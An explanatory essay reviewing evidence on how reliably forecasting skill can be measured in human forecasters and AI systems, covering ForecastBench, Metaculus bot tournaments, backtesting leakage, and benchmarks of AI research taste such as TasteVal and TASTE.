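| Open-mindedness questionnaire | 0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

People who changed their forecasts in small steps were more accurate than those who made large jumps. Having an advanced degree made almost no difference, and people who described themselves as conscientious did slightly worse. Self-rated expertise had no correlation with accuracy, which fits Kahneman and Klein's warning that confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy.

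Forecasters' written explanations also provide some information about their skill. In two datasets that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, forecasters who referred more often to comparison classes (groups of similar past cases) tended to be more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Those who wrote more about the future tended to be less accurate.

These habits are useful signs of skill as long as forecasters don't know they are being judged by them. A forecaster who learns that small, frequent updates are taken as a sign of skill can change a forecast by one percentage point every morning without reading the news.

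The correlation for intelligence tests is probably low partly because the volunteers, who all had degrees, were so similar. Later studies of a more varied group found much stronger correlations. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes a first study in which 170 people recruited on Facebook took about 103 minutes of tests and forecast 15 quantities, and a repeat with 1,194 people and 36 questions. An overall test score correlated with accuracy at about 0.7 in the first study and 0.67 in the second, where it explained about 45% of the variation in accuracy.

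Some of the best tests were short. One measured denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10 because 9 is larger than 1. In the first study, scores on about 17 minutes of well-chosen tests correlated at 0.61 with accuracy, and scores on 38 minutes of tests correlated at 0.67.

Part of this relationship may reflect care more than forecasting ability. Participants had to give five values for each quantity, in the format that some people in Zhu and colleagues' study filled in backwards. Someone who misreads instructions or rushes will do badly on both the tests and the forecasts. This would also help explain why most of the tests gave Merkle and colleagues more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

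*The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, first posted in 2024 by the same research group, combined these tasks with real forecasting questions. Telling the Future, a newsletter by a former Good Judgment Project participant, describes an early version that explained more than 60% of the variation in people's accuracy elsewhere, with about 40% coming from the cognitive tasks alone. That version compared people's forecasts with a bank of earlier ones, so an employer could test a single applicant without assembling a crowd. The forecasting questions still took a month or more to resolve.

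The latest version of the test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in forecasting accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). In the Good Judgment Project, past accuracy explained about 55% (a correlation of 0.74). The comparison isn't fair, because accuracy is easier to predict in a more varied group. No test can explain more of the variation in raw scores than the reliability of those scores allows, so the accuracy scores must also have been very reliable, unless the researchers adjusted for noise.

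The top 20% of scorers on the test were about as accurate as superforecasters, but only two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. Suppose 2% of applicants are as good as superforecasters, and an employer keeps only the top-scoring quarter. That raises the share to about 5%, but it also rejects a third of the applicants who are that good. The test is therefore a good way to shorten a list of applicants but a poor way to make the final choice.

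### Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range questions?

Few old long-range forecasts are precise enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was quite good. But it didn't include a probability, so nobody can tell how confident the forecaster was or calculate a Brier score.

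The best direct evidence comes from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of experts' forecasts that began in the 1980s. Atanasov and Himmelstein report its correlations for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't:

| Comparison | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term questions | 0.53 | 0.44 |
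| Questions inside and outside the expert's field | 0.39 | 0.31 |

Accuracy carried over better from short to long questions than from one subject to another. An organisation choosing people for long-range questions about energy might therefore learn more from their short-range record on energy than from their record on other subjects.

There are reasons to be cautious about the correlations between short-term and long-term scores. Most of the project's forecasts covered only one to five years, so "long-term" did not usually mean decades. Calibration can persist because of a habit, such as always giving cautious probabilities. One lucky guess about a major event, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, could also have improved someone's scores at both ranges. However, noise in both sets of scores would lower the measured correlations below the true ones.

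*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) revisits forecasts that the project collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The forecasts covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which borders would change over periods of 5, 10 and 25 years.

Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast more accurately than non-specialists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better). Specialists in border disputes did no better than non-specialists, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. The researchers concluded that long-range skill exists on some topics, though they had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a chance.

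The result for nuclear weapons rests on very few events. The researchers compared 126 combinations of country, forecast year and time horizon, and found a difference that luck would produce less than once in 1,000 times. But only ten of the 126 outcomes were "yes", and they came from three countries: five from Pakistan's tests in 1998, two from India's tests shortly before, and three from North Korea's first test in 2006. The effective sample size is therefore far smaller than 126, and the evidence is much weaker than the statistical test implies.

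A single event could also have reversed the ranking on another topic. In 1997, the proliferation specialists gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. No nuclear war occurred, and the specialists' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If one had occurred in those ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. The specialists may well have had the better estimate, but 25 years without a nuclear war can't establish that.

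This study compares groups of people, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who were most accurate over five years were also the most accurate over 25. The groups' forecasts also converged at longer ranges. Specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 100 years at 40%, and non-specialists put it at 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would hardly change anyone's estimate of that risk.

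Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament disagreed strongly about the chances of disasters by 2100. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on those questions and the chances they gave to the disasters, so knowing who had been more accurate was little help in deciding which side to believe.

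The institute compared short-range accuracy with beliefs about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those beliefs are right, so its result doesn't mean that short-range accuracy fails to predict long-range accuracy. The 38 short-range questions were also a weak test of who was better. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant, and individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extrapolated the current trend. The questions therefore can't show much about how the best forecasters see the next 75 years.

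The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy over about three years with their accuracy over about eight, though eight years is still much shorter than the time to 2100.

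## Can AI forecasters be ranked more reliably than human ones?

AI forecasters can answer as many questions in a few months as a person might in years, so tests can quickly reveal large differences between them. But the best systems perform so similarly that current tests can't rank them, and developers often replace a model before enough of its questions have resolved.

Models are also easier to compare on equal terms. In early 2026, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots on about 300 questions each, all with the same prompt. This setup removes most of the differences in effort and working conditions that make human forecasters' records harder to compare.

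### What repeated answers can fix

A model may give an event a 60% chance the first time someone asks and 70% the second. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the particular questions that happened to be in the test. Asking each question repeatedly reduces only the prediction noise. In forecasting, each question also has only one outcome, however many times the model answers it.

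Suppose every event has a 50% chance. One model's answers average 50% and its rival's average 60%, and both models' answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of five points. By the standard used earlier, detecting the difference would take about this many questions:

| Answers per question from each model | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 820 |
| Unlimited | 780 |

Ten answers remove nearly all of the avoidable noise, and after that only more questions help.

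These figures assume that the researchers score each answer and then average the scores. The model will do better if they average the answers into one forecast instead, because averaging reduces the random variation between answers. Random variation of five points adds 0.0025 to the expected Brier score of a single answer. Organisers therefore need to decide whether to rank models by their single answers or by their averaged forecasts.

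### Making enough questions

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) call forecasting "an especially sample-hungry capability", because each question reveals one outcome, not the correct probability. Writing good questions by hand is slow, and questions generated automatically from recurring data, such as stock prices, tend to be trivial or correlated.

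The researchers, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, propose having AI agents write and resolve the questions. One agent reads a news article or company report, searches the web and suggests up to seven rough questions. A second agent adds exact resolution criteria, and others reject questions that look ambiguous, too easy or impossible to check. The system produced 14,073 questions from 2,500 starting texts and kept 1,499 of them. One was whether American regulators would approve a particular dry-eye drug by the end of 2025.

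Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then resolved the questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 broke ties. A human expert checked 100 of the results and found four mistakes. The researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound, compared with about 92% on Metaculus. Expert forecasters rejected about a quarter of another sample, mostly because they found the questions trivial or uninteresting.

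Many of the questions also asked whether a large institution would follow through within about three months on something it had announced, and the answer was almost always no. A model that learns this pattern will score better on many questions at once without necessarily being better at forecasting anything else.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. It uses only unresolved questions, so no model can have seen the answers. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, superforecasters outperformed every model.

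Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions starts every two weeks. Half come from templates filled with public data, such as whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a given 30-day period. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A model joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days.

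The main leaderboard measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market's price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster who matches that price gets an adjusted score of zero, and one who beats it gets a negative score. The leaderboard then converts the results to an index on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores about 50.

Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, notes that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. It fell because the index is calculated using the average difficulty of all market questions, which had risen.

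The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, the leading AI systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if its system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce at least as large a gap in the same direction 41% of the time.

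The human forecasts in this comparison come from just 39 superforecasters who forecast once, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and barely updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair, because ForecastBench doesn't show how AI systems compare with superforecasters who work as a team and update their forecasts.

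Market prices cause another problem, because ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. In Dominus's analysis, ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating it. A high rank on market questions may therefore mean only that a system stayed closer to the price than others did.

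### A live tournament

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots and human professionals forecast the same new questions, with the humans' forecasts hidden. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and ten professionals, known as Pros, answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the ten best bots into a team and compared it with the team of Pros. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's scores for each tournament, where zero is a tie and a negative score means that the Pros did better:

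| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The jump between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was about four times its standard error, so the bots almost certainly gained on the Pros. The latest gap has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The teams may be equally good, or either could be several points better.

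The choice of measure matters when teams are this close. In spring 2026, the Pros had the better score on 64% of the shared questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each question were a coin toss. But the average scores were nearly equal because the bots tended to win by larger margins. Nine of the ten individual Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

Alexander (2026) concludes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models are about six months behind. The ForecastBench and Metaculus team results are both consistent with AI equalling top humans, but neither shows that AI is ahead.

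### Is the leader better than the runner-up?

The top two bots in Metaculus's spring tournament were GreeneiBot2, with an average score of 18.9 (95% confidence interval 15.2 to 22.6), and Preseen-Atlas, with 18.3 (13.5 to 23.0). Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of about 1.9 and 2.4. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be:

√(1.9² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.1

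The gap between the two bots' scores is about 0.6 points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the tournament can't show which bot is better. The bots answered nearly the same questions, which should make the comparison more precise. But even if their luck was perfectly correlated, the standard error of the gap couldn't fall below 2.4 − 1.9 = 0.5, so the gap still wouldn't be statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a true gap of this size 80% of the time would take about 26,000 questions, or 90 tournaments.

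Here is the same calculation for two other comparisons, again treating the scores as independent:

| Comparison | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, Metaculus, spring 2026 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Cassi and superforecasters, ForecastBench market questions | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, automatic questions | 0.015 | 0.014 |

Only the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (Brier score 0.134) and GPT-5 (0.149) is larger than its uncertainty. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but both models answered the same 1,499 questions, so much of the luck cancels out when they are compared. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, Gemini 3 Pro came first every time.

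That probably overstates the certainty, because it treats the questions as independent and 121 of them were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. Gemini 3 Pro also helped to resolve the questions, so its forecasts could score well by repeating its own mistakes. But only two of the 100 resolutions the expert checked were the opposite of the correct answer. If 2% of all resolutions were reversed, the errors could explain the whole gap only if Gemini 3 Pro was confidently wrong, and GPT-5 confidently right, on more than a third of the questions with reversed resolutions. That is unlikely, because both models forecast from the same research.

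Even 1,499 questions are too few to detect smaller differences in skill. *Foresight Arena* (2026) calculates that detecting an advantage of 0.003 to 0.008 over the market consensus would take 2,200 to 15,500 predictions.

### Testing on past events

Researchers can test models without waiting for new outcomes by asking them about past events, a method called backtesting. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives agents 287 such questions and lets them search only material published before each question's date. Agents built on eight leading models did worse than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of the questions. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 25% or 75% would do worse than a constant 50% forecast on a quarter of questions.

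The main danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Even the choice of questions can give away an answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a researcher in 2025 using an already resolved question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be no. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in similar ways.

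Search engines can leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, they still got pages about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only after the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Models may also know about events that happened after the stated end of their training data.

A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a model's score. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36 (lower is better). If leaked information about the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a quarter of what it was. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows this with a general formula.

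The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison with five models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the models could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, probably because models know more about the world close to their cutoff. Better performance on older events can therefore reflect legitimate knowledge rather than leakage.

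One recommended way to check whether a model saw the outcomes in training is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at its training cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that can't have seen the outcomes. Without such checks, a ranking based on past events can favour whichever model has the most recent training data.

### Shared luck and shared mistakes

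ForecastBench includes some template questions that require forecasts for up to eight future dates. If the luck on eight such forecasts has a correlation of 0.5, together they provide only about as much evidence of skill as 1.8 independent questions. A stock market crash could also affect the answers to many of the share-price questions.

AI systems often make the same mistakes because they learn from similar data and use similar tools. Bosse and colleagues found that most current agents have trouble using databases that require filling in a form and extracting figures from long documents. If two models miss the same fact, the mistake largely cancels out when researchers compare the models with each other, but not when they compare the models with people.

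Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of averaging forecasts. If models are equally accurate and any two have errors with a correlation of 0.5, averaging the forecasts of an unlimited number of models removes only half of the expected squared error.

### Models that disappear before their questions resolve

Some ForecastBench questions, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, will probably still be open after every model now answering them has been retired. Even short-term questions take time to resolve. GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025, and couldn't join the leaderboard until October 20. According to Dominus's summary of the institute's analysis, only about 70% of the models in the top quarter for market questions after 50 days stayed there.

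In four successive tournaments in 2024 and 2025, Metaculus's best-placed in-house bot used a different model each time: GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1 and o3. A superforecaster's record from several years ago is still evidence about the same person, but a model's record may be weak evidence about its replacement. Among the bots with identical prompts in early 2026, the one using GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the one using the newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6. That gap could easily be luck, but GPT-5.1's record was no basis for assuming that GPT-5.2 would do better.

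Asking more questions at once helps only if they resolve quickly, so it can't show which model forecasts best five years ahead. Researchers can also save the evidence from one date and give it to later models, as Bosse and colleagues did when Gemini 3 Pro came out after their research finished. This lets old and new models answer the same questions from the same evidence, but only until developers train a model on data that includes the outcomes.

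## Can the research taste of AI systems be measured?

Some parts of research taste are much easier to measure than others. Research taste is judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Tests can show whether an AI system predicts experimental results better than chance, because experiments are plentiful and many finish within hours. Tests of experiment design also use real results, but each task takes a lot of work to build, so few tasks exist. Choosing problems is the hardest part to measure, since a good choice can take years to produce results and people rarely learn what the rejected problems would have led to.

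| Part of research taste | Independent outcomes | Noise | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which idea will work | Hundreds or thousands | Low to moderate | Hours or days, or none for published results |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Eight tasks in the main test | High, because results differ greatly between tasks | Up to five days per attempt |
| Choosing problems | Very few | High, because experts disagree about value | Often years |

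To avoid waiting to see how the research turns out, most tests of problem choice compare an AI system's choices with the opinions or publications of human researchers. These tests therefore measure agreement with people, who may be wrong.

### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test from published papers. A model reads descriptions of two ideas from the same paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and predicts which idea did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

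The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs of ideas and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time. Several pairs can come from one paper, so they may not all be independent, but even with a tenth as many pairs, 77% would be almost seven standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they showed it each pair in both orders and counted contradictory answers as wrong, so guessing at random each time would score only 25%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a fifth of the pairs, for example, it was right on 65% of the others. Some of the gain from training may therefore have come from more consistent answers.

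There is much less evidence that the system is better than human experts. The researchers recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The gap of 15.6 percentage points, which Wen and colleagues call a large margin, could easily be luck, because its standard error is about 10 points if the two scores are independent. Taking the best expert on each topic gives 60%, but this figure is too high because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the best experts.

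Published papers are also an unrepresentative sample of ideas, because failed ideas often go unpublished and authors usually report that their own method performed better. A model could therefore do well by recognising which idea was the authors' own. One sign of this would be higher accuracy when the newer idea had performed better, but Wen and colleagues found about the same accuracy when the older idea had.

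They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had already carried out, and it was right 63.6% of the time. If that test is equivalent to 35 independent comparisons, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The result is encouraging but compatible with both guessing and an accuracy close to 77%.

The newer *TasteVal* (2026) tests numerical predictions. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 AI experiments, along with the results of earlier experiments in the same project, and had them predict each experiment's score. They measured errors relative to how much scores usually changed from one experiment to the next. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.61.

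Jaffe and Sherburn also estimated how predictable the results were. They repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each, changing only the random starting conditions, and calculated that even someone who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.21. The best models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and 0.21. The models may be closer to the limit than this suggests, because the estimate leaves out the noise that comes from a programmer being able to carry out the same instructions in slightly different ways.

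### Designing and interpreting experiments

Predicting a result is only useful if it helps a researcher decide what to do next. The main part of TasteVal tests this with eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a separate AI coder runs it on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The model reads the results, then designs another. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total.

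All the models instruct the same coder, so their own programming ability should matter little. Working through a coder doesn't seem to worsen their results, since Claude Opus 4.8 got statistically indistinguishable results when it wrote the code itself.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the baseline took to reach a given score, divided by the time the model took. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

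The researchers tested 20 models, with six runs on each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It was probably more efficient than the expert baseline on tasks like these, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

More runs on the same tasks would barely narrow the interval, because a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Halving its width on a ratio scale would take about four times as many tasks. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, so three attempts at each of 24 more tasks would cost about $660,000.

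The small number of tasks also makes it hard to rank the leading models. On the seven tasks that Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both attempted, their multipliers were 2.25 and 1.68, with widely overlapping intervals. The overlap exaggerates the uncertainty about which model is better, because the luck of which tasks were in the test affects both models. Jaffe and Sherburn say they are more confident in the overall trend than in any one model's multiplier.

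The expert baseline partly reflects luck because it uses the best of two or more attempts. Suppose that experts' efficiency typically varies by a factor of two between attempts and follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The best of three attempts should then be about 1.8 times as efficient as a typical one. A model 2.3 times as efficient as the best attempt would therefore be about 4.1 times as efficient as a typical one.

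If half of the variation between attempts is luck, the winning experts should be only about 1.3 times as efficient as a typical attempt when they try a new task of the same kind. The model would then be about three times as efficient as those experts. The models' multipliers are averages over six runs, so they don't benefit from luck in the same way. The baseline is therefore harder to beat than the experts' repeatable skill, especially on tasks that more experts attempted.

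### Why one measure shows much faster progress

The leading models' experimental taste, measured by compute multiplier, has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline gets 1. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no significant acceleration. Over a year, the recent compute-multiplier rate would mean a 16-fold improvement, and the final-score rate a 1.8-fold one.

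Both figures can be right, because extra computing time usually brings diminishing gains. Suppose the best expert reaches a score of 0.9 after 10 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that needs 40 hours to reach 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25. A later model that reaches 1.0 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The final score rose by 11%, while the compute multiplier quadrupled.

The compute multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing time better judgment would save, and the final score for estimating how much better the resulting system will be. Neither measure justifies saying that taste itself doubles at a fixed rate.

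The choice greatly affects forecasts of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into an existing forecasting model, its median date for AI far beyond human ability moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the trend continues, that it also holds in the much larger experiments leading AI companies run, and that abilities TasteVal doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

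### Tasks with quick feedback

TasteVal's scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes and has little noise. This makes skill easier to measure, but it also changes which skills matter, because a researcher can try many small variations and keep whatever works. When there is no fast and accurate score, a researcher has to decide what would count as progress, and may spend months on an idea before learning it was bad.

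Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this difference by hiding the scoring method and the practice scores on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without them.

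Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This weakness could do more harm in research with noisy results than it did in TasteVal.

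We can learn little about originality from these tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final solutions and found none with a major component new to the literature, nor did they find any among the human solutions. Most of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, so the tasks may not have given anyone much reason to invent something.

### Agreement with experts

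Many research proposals can't be tested in 40 hours of computing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead tested whether models share experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, and the model has to pick the higher-scored one. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time. Other researchers agreed with the first researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

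With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or about 5 percentage points. Here are several comparisons, treating the pairs and the scores as independent:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and guessing | 10 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| Fable 5 at high and low reasoning effort | 12 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5 and the lowest-scoring model | 19 | 7.2 | 2.6 |
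| Other researchers and Fable 5 | 17 | 6.9 | 2.5 |

The gap between the researchers and Fable 5 is the most convincing, but it could still be due to chance. The 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs. If the 92 pairs provide less information than about 58 independent pairs would, the gap is no longer significant by this calculation. However, mistakes in the preferences used as correct answers affect both scores, which should make the comparison somewhat more precise.

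The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models is much weaker evidence of a real difference than 2.6 standard errors suggests, because these two are the extremes of a group of 19. If 19 models guessed randomly and independently, the best should score about 60% and the worst about 40%, close to the actual range of 60% to 41%. Similar models probably make some of the same guesses, which would narrow the range expected from chance, so a few of the differences may be real, but the test can't rank the models.

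Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues note that both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Their scores are weak evidence that they have worse judgment than Fable 5, because a model that scores 50% is only about 1.4 standard errors behind it. By the standard used earlier, even distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from one that guesses takes about 200 independent pairs.

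Scores below 50% can also come from a consistent mistake. Fable 5 was right on 60% of all pairs and 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points, or about three more correct answers.

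In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objects that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to think. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. The objection is reasonable if the test is meant to show how good their judgment can be, but it matters less if the test is meant to show how well they screen proposals quickly.

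### How noisy labels limit a test

The preferences that count as correct answers in TASTE are called labels. If a label is wrong, a model with perfect judgment loses a point for disagreeing with it. Suppose that labels are right with probability a, and that a judge picks the better proposal with probability s. If their mistakes are independent, the judge's measured accuracy is:

sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)

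The second term covers cases where the judge makes the same mistake as the label, which are scored as correct. A perfect judge has s = 1 and scores a, so a is the highest possible score.

Nobody knows a directly, but agreement between researchers gives an estimate. If two researchers are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, they agree with probability A = a² + (1 − a)². Noise in the labels also pulls every judge's score toward 50%, which multiplies the number of pairs needed to detect a judge's skill by about 1/(2A − 1):

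| Preferences used as labels | Agreement (A) | Estimated ceiling (a) | Pairs needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first impressions | 53% | 62% | 17 times as many |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 2.8 times |
| The 92 pairs in TASTE | 77% | 87% | 1.9 times |

Using only confident preferences with a large gap in scores therefore makes the test far more efficient, but also easier than real life, where researchers often have to choose between proposals that look about equally good.

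If the ceiling is 87%, Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. The researchers' 77% is below the ceiling, so a model with better judgment than theirs could score higher. But all ten researchers came from two organisations. If they share the same mistaken assumptions, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a model that disagrees with them for good reasons will score poorly.

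Better labels can't remove every disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, which is noise. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and an experiment could in principle settle many of those. A further 21% came from weighing a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality differently, and these may have no single right answer.

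*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied such differences by training a separate model to imitate each of five raters: two PhD researchers and three AI systems. The model trained on the first researcher's ratings predicted the second researcher's preferences 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the model trained on the second researcher's own ratings. The model trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings predicted another AI system's preferences 91% of the time, but the two researchers' preferences only 54% and 46% of the time. Two people are too few to represent human taste, but these results are a reason to check AI judges against human ones before using them as a substitute.

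Experts disagree about finished papers too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large AI conference, sent some submissions to two independent committees to compare their decisions. Wen and colleagues put the agreement in 2021 at 75.8%. Chance alone would produce much of this agreement, because the conference rejects most papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. If they accepted a quarter and agreed 75.8% of the time, each would reject about half of the papers that the other accepted.

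The experts who predicted research outcomes for Wen and colleagues agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, which the paper describes as similar to the conference figure. Each expert's own vote counted toward the majority, so even five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The experts' agreement was therefore only a little above chance.

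### Running the rejected experiments

Researchers normally carry out the project they prefer and never learn how the alternatives would have turned out. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided this problem on a small scale. Six AI models read seven recent papers about language processing and proposed five cheap experiments for each paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. They ranked their proposals and estimated the probability that each result would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then tried to carry out all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

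The auditors and other AI judges rated 194 of the experiments as sound, valuable and new. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than taking the first experiment each model had written down.

The models' probabilities were more accurate than a base rate, but not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five proposals. The proposing model had also read the paper's code and searched the literature, but this extra work didn't clearly improve its forecasts.

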